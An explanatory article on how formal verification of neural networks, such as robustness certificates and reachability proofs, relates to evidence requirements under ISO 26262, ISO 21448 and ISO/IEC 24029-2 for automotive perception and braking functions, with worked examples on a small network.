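# Neural network formal verification as evidence under automotive safety standards

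## What the standards ask for and what a neural network proof states

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design has a stated property. Testing tries a program on chosen inputs, whereas a proof covers every input in a set, even an infinite one. Over the past decade, researchers have extended the technique to neural networks, the trained functions that driver assistance and automated driving systems use to find pedestrians, lanes and other vehicles in camera images.

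Car makers develop safety-related electronics under international standards. One of these, ISO 26262, lists formal verification among its methods for software whose failure could cause the worst harm. Whether a proof about a neural network can serve as that verification for a real vehicle is an open question. The question is hard to state precisely because safety engineers and verification researchers use different vocabularies.

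### From a hazard to a software requirement

The ISO 26262 series concerns functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) quotes the standard's definition of a hazard, which begins "a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour". Harm here means physical injury or damage to people's health.

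Failure to brake is a convenient example because a public study follows it through the early steps of ISO 26262. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, written for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) applied the standard's first edition to an ordinary hydraulic brake with antilock, traction and stability electronics. They identified nine vehicle-level hazards. One is insufficient deceleration, which means that the car slows too little or not at all when it should slow down.

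Analysts then give the hazard three grades in each of a set of driving situations. Becker and colleagues wrote out 201 such situations. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how likely the car is to be in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how hard it would be for the driver or other people nearby to avoid the harm. A table in the standard turns the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, or into "QM" where ordinary quality management is enough. When all three grades are 1 or above, the result depends only on their sum. Ten gives D, nine C, eight B, seven A, and anything lower QM.

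Becker and colleagues consider a driver who brakes hard at between 40 and 100 km/h in heavy traffic and loses control of the car's forward motion. They grade this situation S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which add up to ten and give ASIL D. An evasive manoeuvre at higher speed with failed stability electronics is just as dangerous and just as hard to control, but drivers seldom perform one, so it gets E2, and the total of eight gives ASIL B. Each hazard takes the worst level from any of its situations, so insufficient deceleration is rated ASIL D. These grades are expert judgements, and experts differ. The analysts never agreed on the controllability of another hazard, unintended propulsion.

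The analysts derive safety goals from the hazards. These goals are top-level requirements on the whole vehicle function. For the failure to brake, the goal is to "prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all vehicle operating conditions". The goal carries ASIL D because its hazard does, and every requirement that engineers derive from it inherits that level. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how engineers refine a goal into functional requirements, then into technical ones, and finally into requirements on hardware and software. The brake study produced 198 functional requirements for its eight goals. One dangerous case on its list is that another system, such as adaptive cruise control, requests braking and the brake's control module does not raise the hydraulic pressure. A software requirement can forbid this, and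 a tester or a proof tool can check the code against that requirement.

The ASIL determines how rigorous development must be, and Part 6 of the standard grades software methods, including formal verification, by level. This scheme relies on rigour to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Salay and Czarnecki point out that it does not centre on measuring how often software makes errors.

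The evidence goes into a safety case, whose core is the assurance argument, the documented reasoning that links evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, report that ISO 26262 defines this argument as one showing that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from development satisfies them. Even a flawless proof that a network meets one requirement does not address requirements that were never specified.

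### When nothing is broken and the car still does not brake

In an emergency braking function with a neural network at the front of the chain, the network detects pedestrians in camera images, and detecting one close ahead triggers a request to the brake. If a person in dark clothes crosses at dusk and the network doesn't detect them, no request reaches the brake. The car hits the pedestrian even though the hydraulics, the wiring and every line of code work as designed.

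Such cases fall under a second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It deals with functional insufficiencies, which are limits of a correctly built function rather than faults in it. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it, while ISO 21448 covers the function itself. A table in ISO 21448 explicitly lists the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms as within that standard's scope. But ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be interpreted as a systematic fault, meaning a design error rather than a worn-out part, and that engineers can draw on both standards when they derive requirements. ISO now lists the 2022 edition as due for revision, and a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, directly addresses artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

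Formal verification appears in the method tables of ISO 26262, the standard for faults, but most neural network proofs address a weakness that falls under ISO 21448. The introduction to ISO 21448 lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazardous behaviour. The measures it gives as examples are technical reviews, scenario tests, simulation, long-term driving and field monitoring, but not mathematical proof. Anyone who offers a robustness proof as safety evidence therefore has to argue that it is relevant, and cannot just cite a table entry.

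Specification is a bigger problem than the choice of standard. ISO 26262 presupposes that engineers can specify a component completely and check each refinement against its specification. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian would be. Rules capture such a category only in part, and people also need examples, which is why developers train a network for the task instead of programming it. But a training set is a poor substitute for a specification, because it lists finitely many cases and a specification can cover infinitely many. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) describes perception components as generally underspecified, with dataset samples used in place of requirements.

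Salay and colleagues suggested in 2017 that developers use partial specifications where they can. Nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, but developers can require that anything the network classifies as a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall, and then check whether the trained network meets that requirement. Neural network proofs address partial requirements like this one.

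### Properties and local robustness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed the methods under one notation. They treat the trained network as a fixed function f that turns a list of numbers x into a list of numbers y. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The usual example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A property then has the form

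x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

The formula means that for every input in the set X, the output lies in the set Y. It has no terms for vehicles, roads or pedestrians, which enter only through a person's choice of X and Y.

Local robustness is the property that a network's output stays acceptable for every input within a stated distance of one given input. Take an image x₀ whose correct class is k, and a small distance ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

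‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ yₖ > yⱼ for every class j ≠ k

where yⱼ is the network's score for class j. A proof of this statement is a certificate for x₀. Researchers commonly measure the distance with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single input number, so that every pixel may become brighter or darker by up to ε independently of its neighbours. Another common choice is the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up all the changes. Liu and colleagues give the reason for both: they lead to linear constraints. That is a mathematical convenience, and it has nothing to do with traffic. Dusk, or rain on the lens, changes an image in a quite different pattern.

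Some certificates also define k as the class the network assigns to x₀, whether or not that class is correct. Such a certificate shows only that the classification is stable, so a network that consistently classifies a pedestrian as a shadow can still be certified.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden values and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

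h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.2)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the inputs are two scaled sensor readings, and y is a score that triggers an emergency brake when it reaches 0.6. At the readings (1.0, 0.5), the score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the car brakes. If each reading can be off by up to 0.1, then X contains every pair with x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6, which is an ℓ∞ neighbourhood with ε = 0.1. Y contains every y of at least 0.6. The question is whether the car brakes for all readings in X.

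Interval bounds are the least compute-intensive way to find out. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so h₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7]. Similarly, h₂ lies in [0.2, 0.4], so the sum y lies in [0.5, 1.1]. The lower bound is below 0.6, so the result is inconclusive. These bounds are correct but loose. For y to reach 0.5, x₂ would have to be 0.6 in the formula for h₁ and 0.4 in the formula for h₂, which is impossible for a single reading. Interval bounds ignore that the two neurons share an input, and in a deep network this looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

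Linear bounds preserve the connection because the verifier carries formulas in terms of the inputs through the network instead of just numbers. In the example, both ReLUs receive positive values everywhere in X and pass them on unchanged, so y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − 0.2) = x₁ − 0.2. The second reading, x₂, cancels out, so y lies in [0.7, 0.9] and the property holds.

Larger networks contain ReLUs that receive both positive and negative values, for which no single straight line is exact. If the incoming value z ranges from −1 to 1, the verifier can enclose the ReLU between the line 0 below and the line (z + 1)/2 above. At z = 0 the upper line gives 0.5 although the true value is 0, and this slack again accumulates. Much of the skill in verification is in choosing the lines well. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports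 that the winning tool that year, α,β-CROWN, optimizes its bounds by gradient ascent, the same kind of stepwise improvement that developers use to train networks.

When the bounds leave a problem unresolved, branch-and-bound divides it into smaller ones. In the example, the verifier can split the range of x₂ at 0.5 and repeat the interval calculation on each half. For x₂ from 0.4 to 0.5, h₁ is at least 0.4 and h₂ at least 0.2. For x₂ from 0.5 to 0.6, both are at least 0.3. In both halves y is at least 0.6, so even crude intervals now prove the property, though with no margin. A verifier can also split on a neuron, so that a ReLU's input is positive in one branch and not in the other. Within each branch, that ReLU is exactly linear. Splitting continues until the bounds settle every piece, a counterexample is found or time runs out. With n undecided neurons there can be as many as 2ⁿ pieces.

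Solver-based search looks for an input that violates the desired property. The verifier gives a solver the network's equations, the input limits and the opposite of the property, here y < 0.6, and the solver searches for values that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property holds. In the example, each ReLU is either on or off, which makes four cases. The input limits exclude every case except the one with both on. In that case y = x₁ − 0.2 is at least 0.7, which contradicts y < 0.6. Modern solvers use each contradiction to identify other combinations they can skip. NeuralSAT, second in the 2025 competition, combines this technique with approximate bounds on the network.

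Verifiers can also compute a network's reachable set, the set of all outputs it can produce from inputs in X, and check that this set lies inside Y. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes an exact method that pushes polytopes (shapes with flat sides) through the network layer by layer, then solves several linear programs to test whether the result lies inside Y. Many tools reduce computation by using a simpler shape that encloses the true set. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, does this both for a network alone and for a network that controls a system in a closed loop, such as a car that has to keep its distance. Closed-loop results bound the vehicle's motion, so they are closer to a safety goal than a statement about class scores is, but they require a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings.

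### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. On the small network, they did not give a false answer, but they did not give a useful one. Solver-based search is complete for ReLU networks, and so is branch-and-bound if it splits neurons until each piece is linear and then solves the pieces exactly.

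"Given enough time" can mean a very long time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) cites a 2021 result by Sälzer and Lange that reachability is NP-complete even for the simplest networks, so the running time of every known algorithm grows explosively in the worst cases. The competition organizers therefore limit the time for each problem and allow at most six hours in total for each group of related problems. A tool that runs out of time scores nothing.

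For a safety case, soundness matters far more than completeness. Engineers can use other evidence for true claims that an incomplete verifier fails to prove, but an unsound one puts a false claim into the argument as if it were proven. The competition's scoring reflects this, with 10 points for a correct answer and a deduction of 150 for an incorrect one. But nobody knows the correct answers in advance. Kaulen and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree, the organizers accept a claimed violation if and only if the tool supplies a counterexample that works when they run it through the network. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

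Rounding can produce false proofs. The branch-and-bound calculation above gave exactly 0.6, and a computer that rounds in the wrong direction could accept a bound that is actually slightly lower. Liu and colleagues exclude floating-point arithmetic from their survey, while the developers of PyRAT, which placed third in the 2025 competition, claim that their tool is sound under it. Some tools described as verifiers can also return results that are not proofs. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes a statistical option for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced a seventh competition for July 2026, so the ranking of tools may already have changed.

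### What would have to be true

Suppose a sound verifier has certified an emergency brake's pedestrian network around some image x₀. What would have to be true for this certificate to support the goal of preventing insufficient braking?

The output set Y would have to express a software requirement derived from the goal. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, cite an example in which the requirement that the car stop at a crossing when a pedestrian is crossing leads, among other things, to the requirement that the detector place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position. A verifier could use the 50 cm figure, but Salay and colleagues found no general method for deriving such component requirements from system requirements. One published template has a system-level claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles and a component-level claim that a detector identifies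 traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but no argument connecting the two figures.

Their own template starts from the probability of a crash caused by misperception and breaks it down by dangerous scenario and pattern of error. Missing a distant vehicle may be harmless, while several misses in a row during a left turn may be fatal. The resulting requirements limit how often certain sequences of errors occur on the road. A certificate covers one frame and contains no frequencies, so relating it to such a limit requires further argument.

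The input set X would have to contain the inputs the camera will deliver. On the small network, the proof covers first readings down to 0.9. If dusk lowers that reading to 0.75 while the other stays at 0.5, the score is 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 and the car does not brake. The proof is still true, because it does not cover a reading of 0.75. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) calls for safety requirements that state which facts the car must perceive, and with how much uncertainty, across the situations of its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the function is meant to work. Small neighbourhoods around test images cover far less than that, so someone has to argue why proofs about them support a claim about the whole ODD.

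The network in the car would also have to compute the same function as the one the verifier analysed, and the camera, the planning software and the brake would have to behave as the argument assumes. *The missing link* takes up a proposal by the computer scientist John Rushby that the inner steps of a safety case be strictly deductive, with generalization from evidence only at the bottom, where test results come in. A proof seems ideal for this structure because it needs no generalization within X, but it does not cover inputs outside X, and the pedestrian at dusk may well be outside. Engineers have to justify X, Y and everything around the network by other means, which leaves open how much of a safety goal proofs can support.

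## ISO 26262 Part 6: formal verification at high integrity levels

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development, lists methods in tables and grades each one for each ASIL. In the notation that Salay and colleagues reproduce, "++" means the standard highly recommends the method at that level, "+" means it recommends the method, and "o" means it makes no recommendation for or against it.

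Formal verification appears in the tables for software architecture and for software units, the smallest separately developed pieces of a program. According to AbsInt, a vendor of static analysis tools, the standard recommends it for architecture at ASIL C and D. The standard recommends control flow and data flow analysis, which trace the order of a program's instructions and the movement of its data, at A and B and highly recommends them at C and D. Even at ASIL D, the highest level, formal verification therefore ranks below these two more routine analyses. AbsInt uses the table numbers of the first edition (2011). It gives no separate grade for formal verification of units, reporting only that the standard recommends or highly recommends the static methods as a group at all levels. A safety case that relies on the unit entry should take the grade from the 2018 edition itself.

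A developer can also depart from the tables by giving reasons. A public example is NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, a chapter of the chip maker's process for safety software. It goes through clauses of the 2018 edition and states which process steps meet each requirement or recommendation, and why they are enough. The standard recommends pair programming, in which two engineers write code together, but NVIDIA does not use it because its engineers live in different places, increasingly work from home and develop software at different speeds. NVIDIA also omits error guessing, in which testers use experience to pick inputs likely to expose a fault, because its other ways of deriving tests give enough confidence.

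The standard allows this kind of reasoning in places. For example, when tests cover too little of a unit's code, developers must either add test cases or provide a rationale. A company could similarly provide a rationale for using a neural network proof, but it would have to show that the proof serves the same purpose as the method it replaces.

### A contract, a proof and a reviewer

NVIDIA's process also shows what formal verification can prove about ordinary code. The company uses SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada without the features that make programs hard to analyse. Developers attach contracts to each subprogram, a named piece of code that other code can call. These contracts include preconditions, which must be true when a call starts, and postconditions, which must be true when it ends. The tool GNATprove then tries to prove that the code satisfies its contracts.

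Consider the requirement that a brake's control module raise the hydraulic pressure when another system requests braking. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a subprogram receives a requested deceleration r in metres per second squared and sets a pressure p in bar. Its contract might be

0 ≤ r ≤ 10 ⇒ 10r ≤ p ≤ 100

The code multiplies r by 12 and caps the result at 100. If 12r is at most 100, then p = 12r, which is at least 10r. Otherwise p = 100, which is also at least 10r because r is at most 10. The contract therefore holds for every permitted r, without anyone having to choose test values. GNATprove also checks the calling code. If another part of the program could pass r = 11, it would break the precondition and the calling code's proof would fail. The tool also proves the absence of run-time errors such as division by zero, numeric overflow and writing past the end of a buffer.

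NVIDIA asks its engineers to turn as many requirements as possible into contracts, which they write in the file that declares the unit's interface, separate from the implementation. GNATprove first checks that the contracts are consistent with each other. Someone other than the author then reviews whether the requirements are correct and complete, which no tool can do. GNATprove later checks the code against the contracts. If a fully loaded car really needs 13 bar for each unit of deceleration, the code above brakes too weakly, but GNATprove will still prove that it satisfies its contracts.

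A successful proof can replace a lot of other verification work when the contract captures the requirement. NVIDIA does not test requirements that GNATprove has proved, and it exempts proven code from its limit on code complexity. At ASIL D, it accepts only a formal proof as an explanation for code that no test has reached. It uses inspection and testing for requirements that engineers cannot express as contracts. This is NVIDIA's own account of its process, not an assessor's verdict. The process also depends on confidence in the tools, which their developer, AdaCore, has qualified for ASIL D work.

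The contract has the same form as the network property x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where the precondition corresponds to X and the postcondition to Y. They differ in how much of the requirement the formula expresses. For the brake, an engineer can write the whole requirement in one line.

### How much of Part 6 applies to a neural network

In their 2017 analysis, Salay and colleagues counted 34 techniques in Part 6 that apply to software units and judged that about 40% of them make no sense for a machine-learned component. One is the rule against reusing variable names, which is meant to keep code clear for human readers and has no counterpart in a trained network. The researchers recommended that the standard describe each technique by its intent, so that developers could meet it by other means.

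In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki extended the assessment to all of Part 6, where they counted 83 methods in 16 categories, from coding guidelines to tests of the complete embedded software. They identify two obstacles: the specification is missing, and nobody can read a trained neural network the way an engineer reads code. This lack of interpretability rules out inspections and walk-throughs, in which people examine the implementation by hand. They argue that it also affects formal verification, because engineers have to understand an implementation to interpret the results of analysing it.

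To measure the damage, they computed a score for each ASIL a:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods m of one type, either verification or testing. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at ASIL a and 1 if it recommends it. C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable when an obstacle is present and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of methods that remain usable, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them.

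The standard's short table of error-handling mechanisms illustrates the arithmetic, although these scores do not include it. At ASIL D, the table highly recommends graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy, and recommends static recovery and error-correcting codes. The weights add up to 6, so the score would be 4/6, or 0.67, if developers could not use parallel redundancy. At ASIL B, the standard makes no recommendation on parallel redundancy, so losing it would leave the score at 1.

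Salay and Czarnecki then averaged the scores over the four ASILs:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply. Without interpretability, three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, but testing is barely affected because most tests only look at inputs and outputs. A pedestrian detector lacks both a specification and interpretability, a case the table doesn't cover. A method would have to work without either to count, so the combined scores can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

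These figures measure how well the standard's methods fit neural networks, but they don't directly measure how safe a network is. They depend on the authors' judgement of which methods apply and on the 2011 edition, which ISO has since withdrawn. The weighting matters especially for formal verification. Under the grades that AbsInt reports for architecture at ASIL D, losing control flow analysis counts twice as much as losing formal verification.

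### The missing specification

Salay and Czarnecki's first remedy is to avoid machine learning where possible. They propose a new requirement that developers assess whether a safety requirement needs a learned component, and write a conventional program if it does not. For example, "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" needs learning, but engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely and implement it with lidar or radar and signal processing. The obstacle requirement is also stronger, since pedestrians are obstacles, so it may be enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting anything. A car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles would still need to know which one is a person.

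Where learning is necessary, Salay and Czarnecki propose replacing the complete specification with two documents, one containing the strongest partial specification that developers can write and the other containing requirements for the training and test data. Reviewers would check that the two documents together adequately cover the possible inputs.

A partial specification can include necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and invariants. The height limit that Salay and colleagues suggested in 2017 is a necessary condition because every pedestrian has to meet it. A sufficient condition might be that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and upright, is a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair does not meet this condition but is still a pedestrian, so it cannot serve as a definition. An invariant describes changes that should not affect the classification,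 such as falling snow or different lighting.

All of these run into what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition describes "pedestrian" in terms of "leg", "torso" and "head", which are just as hard to define in pixels. A verifier needs limits on input values, so someone would have to translate the height limit into a set of pixel arrays before the verifier could prove anything. A neighbourhood of radius ε around an image needs no such translation, which is probably one reason so many published proofs are about neighbourhoods. Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing a body with a wire-frame model instead of logical formulas. But building such a model involves some training on examples, so a proof based on it would depend on another learned component.

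Khlaaf and Ryan are more pessimistic in *Verification of the learned model*, their guidance for the University of York. They argue that the specifications of perception systems are unbounded and do not lend themselves to constraints that a tool can prove. They also doubt the value of local robustness, which they call pointwise robustness, because the neighbourhoods are arbitrary, meaningful ones are hard to define, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which a classifier should be stable. They find it unclear which claim in an assurance argument a robustness proof would support. They see more promise in using Reluplex, an early solver-based verifier, on networks that implement a function engineers could have specified and programmed conventionally.

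If a complete specification exists, Salay and Czarnecki want a conventional program instead of a network. If the task needs a network, the verifier has only a partial specification. A proof of a partial specification can still be useful because it can rule out one dangerous kind of error over an infinite set of images, which a test set cannot do. But NVIDIA can omit tests after a SPARK proof because the contract states the requirement, whereas a partial proof about a network gives no similar reason to omit tests of behavior the specification doesn't cover.

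### Inference code and trained weights

A neural network in a car consists of inference code and weights. The inference code is an ordinary program that reads an image, multiplies matrices and outputs the results. The weights are the numbers that training produced. Conventional verification works on the code, and there is a good case for requiring it.

Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial tool, Polyspace Bug Finder, on the C and C++ source code of YOLO, a widely used network for detecting objects in images. They did not analyse the network's trained behaviour. The tool reported memory leaks and many places where the code releases memory without checking that the operation is valid. According to Khlaaf and Ryan, this could lead the program to load incorrect but plausible weights. In a demonstration program for live video, two parts of the code could access the same image buffer at once. If this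 corrupted an image during classification, the network could miss objects or detect ones that aren't there. Such bugs are especially hard to assess in a neural network, because the effect of one wrong number depends on how sensitive the network is to it.

Bug Finder looks for faults but does not prove their absence. Sound static analysers, which AbsInt counts among formal methods, can prove the absence of whole classes of run-time errors. A team could also write the inference code in SPARK and prove that each layer computes the correct weighted sums. C and C++ have far better verification support than Python, the language of many machine learning frameworks. Khlaaf and Ryan found hardly any verification techniques for Python when they wrote the guidance.

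A proof that the inference code is correct holds for any weights, so the same verified program can run an excellent pedestrian detector or one that misses everybody in dark clothes. Khlaaf and Ryan explain why the usual approach does not cover what the network has learned. Formal methods depend on engineers being able to infer what software does from its source code, but the design of a learning system determines how it learns, not what it will learn.

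### Five purposes of unit verification

Once code and weights are treated separately, a network proof can be placed within Part 6. Salay and Czarnecki put such techniques under more than one entry in the table for software units. They discuss formal verification of learned models under the entry of that name, but put solver-based property checking of networks under static code analysis. They describe searching for inputs that produce wrong outputs as a promising form of semi-formal verification. The purpose of verification matters more than the label, and the 2011 edition lists five purposes for software units.

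One purpose of verification is to show **compliance with the hardware-software interface**. For example, the camera has to deliver images in the format and at the rate that the software expects. A proof about the network assumes that the input numbers have already arrived, so it provides no evidence of this compliance.

A network proof serves to show that the software fulfils its safety requirements, as far as engineers can express a requirement as an input set X and an output set Y. The standard also requires traceability, so engineers must be able to trace the property back to the requirement and on to the safety goal. If they chose the ε in a robustness certificate because the verifier could handle it, the certificate is true of the network but can't be traced to a requirement, so it doesn't show that any requirement is fulfilled.

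A proof about a neural network is partial evidence that the source code complies with its design specification. If the weights count as part of the implementation, the proof shows that they produce some of the intended behaviour. But the literal source code is the inference code, and a verifier normally assumes that this code calculates the layers correctly, so engineers have to establish that separately.

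A proof about a neural network does not help show compliance with the coding guidelines, because their rules about variable names and pointers apply to the inference code. Engineers can check those rules with ordinary tools.

A proof about the network as its developers exported it is not evidence of compatibility with the target hardware unless the verifier models the rounding and compiled code on the car's chip.

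NVIDIA's account of the 2018 edition also includes the aim of confidence that a unit has no unintended functionality, which is difficult to achieve for neural networks. For SPARK code, the company points out that contracts state which variables a subprogram reads and writes and fully express the changes it may make to data, so the proof leaves little room for unintended behaviour. Proving a partial property of a network still leaves a great deal of room for it, because the network may behave well throughout X but have learned something absurd about images just outside it. Salay and Czarnecki even count passing a test for the wrong reason as unintended functionality, and ask developers to analyse why each test passed or failed.

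### Questions from the Swedish car industry

Engineers in industry ran into the same problems. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops about neural networks for perception, held with Swedish companies that included car and truck makers. The participants discussed a camera-based animal detector and could not settle basic questions about ISO 26262, such as whether a neural network is a software unit or a larger component, what complete test coverage means for a network, and which measures of accuracy belong in its requirements.

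They also asked whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure, so that the standard's numerical targets for hardware would apply. ISO 26262 treats hardware and software failures differently. Salay and Czarnecki explain that a very low error rate is acceptable for hardware because nobody can eliminate random failures, whereas software developers can correct every error on an input they know about. Each failure on a test set therefore needs careful assessment, at every ASIL. Neural networks usually have some errors left on their test sets, and treating the networks as hardware would make those errors easier to accept. But a network's errors are not random in the way that a worn-out part fails at random, because the same image produces the same mistake each time.

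Some workshop participants asked for a formal or semi-formal notation for the safety requirements of neural networks, and defining verifiable requirements appeared to be one of the greatest challenges. Borg and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on verifying and validating learning systems and found that none of the proposed solutions addressed requirements specification. Much of the workshop discussion focused instead on a "safety cage", a separate supervisor that recognizes unfamiliar inputs and hands control to software without machine learning.

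Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in 2017, 20 of whom worked mainly in the automotive industry. The median respondent considered formal methods "moderately" promising. Respondents rated simulated test cases highest overall, and 18 called them extremely promising. The survey used a convenience sample and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so it is weak evidence about which methods work. It does suggest that safety engineers were not relying on proofs to solve the problem.

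### The third edition

Borg and colleagues expected that closing the gap would take new standards as well as updates to ISO 26262. ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts parts of Part 6 for artificial intelligence, and is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. According to UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), preparatory work began in autumn 2023, artificial intelligence is among the topics that need updates, and the new edition is expected in 2027 at the earliest.

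As of October 2026, ISO lists the new Part 6, which is to replace the 2018 edition, as a draft at the enquiry stage. It needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and then a confirmation vote on a final text (ISO, 2026), so the grades for formal verification could still change. The draft exempts systems already under development when the new edition comes out, so a project now collecting evidence for a neural network will probably have to justify that evidence against the 2018 tables.

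## ISO/IEC 24029-2: a standard method for robustness proofs

ISO 26262 recommends formal verification but does not explain how to apply it to a neural network. ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. The joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) developed it with the European standards body CEN. It covers every industry, and its examples include medical scans, aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars.

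In the basic procedure, a developer describes the network as a mathematical model that captures all its possible behaviour, writes the requirement as a formula, and runs a formal method to check the model against the formula. The result is a proof, a counterexample or neither. ISO/IEC presents this as complementing statistical analysis, which can provide evidence that a network keeps its performance under varying conditions but cannot prove it.

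### Domains and attributes

A proof needs a set of inputs, which 24029-2 calls the domain and describes by attributes of the environment. In one of its examples, a face detector needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% visible. For a pedestrian detector, the attributes might be the person's distance, the light level and how much of the body a parked car hides. Such a description is much closer to an operational design domain than a neighbourhood of radius ε is.

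The verifier still works on pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256³⁰⁷² forms, a number with about 7,400 digits. Somebody has to translate "dusk" into limits on those pixel values. ISO/IEC calls these limits a proxy specification because they stand in for the real change in the environment. The developer has to judge how closely they resemble real dusk.

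The standard separates local properties from global ones. Its example of a local property takes an image that the network correctly classifies as a car and requires the same answer for every rotation of up to 5 degrees. The guarantee does not extend to any other image in the test set. A global property holds for all possible inputs, and developers can state one when each input has its own meaning. An adaptive cruise control network that receives a gap in metres and two speeds is a good candidate, since engineers know which values can occur. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so global properties are much harder to define for a camera network.

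### Four kinds of property

**Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. ISO/IEC recommends a stability criterion for any decision that a network makes, such as a classification. The closed form of a stability property has a yes-or-no answer. An example is the proof that the small braking network from the first section reaches its braking score of 0.6 for all readings within 0.1 of (1.0, 0.5). In the open form, the goal is to find the largest stable domain. As long as both ReLUs are active, the score is x₁ − 0.2, which reaches 0.6 at x₁ = 0.8, so the largest stable neighbourhood has a radius of 0.2. The open form is more informative because it gives engineers a number to compare with the sensor's real error.

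Using a stability criterion requires knowing the correct output for every input in the domain. If the domain includes images with a pedestrian on the road and others in which the pedestrian has left it, an output that stays the same will be wrong for some of them.

**Sensitivity** is how much the output varies, and developers usually check it against a threshold. (A note to the definition seems to be backwards, because it describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative.) ISO/IEC considers sensitivity especially suitable for networks that estimate a quantity. For example, a developer might require that camera noise change the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead by no more than 1 m. But a network that always outputs 50 m would pass because it has no sensitivity, so the developer also has to compare the output with the true distance.

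**Relevance** ranks the inputs by their influence on the output, and the developer compares this ranking with an expected one. In the standard's example, the pixels that matter most for recognizing a vehicle should lie on a particular part of it, such as the wheels. On the braking network, a relevance check shows that the second reading has no influence on the score anywhere in the proved neighbourhood, which the stability proof did not reveal. If the two readings come from a camera and a radar meant to back each other up, the network has failed to use the radar, even though its decision is provably stable.

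Relevance is also the property most open to dispute. ISO/IEC acknowledges that two networks can have very different rankings that are both acceptable, and suggests that experts could settle disagreements by voting. A safety case should present the result of such a vote as expert judgement, even if a tool calculated the ranking rigorously.

**Reachability** properties cover a network's operation in its environment over many steps. The developer specifies failure states that the system must avoid or goal states that it must reach, and supplies a model of how each action changes the situation. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m behind a stopped vehicle, and a verifier has proved that the network requests full braking within one second. If the environment model assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car covers at most 15 m before braking and 15²/(2 × 8) ≈ 14 m while braking, so it stops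 just short of the vehicle. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs 15 + 28 = 43 m and crashes. The proof about the network holds in both cases, so the conclusion that the car is safe depends on the deceleration assumed in the environment model.

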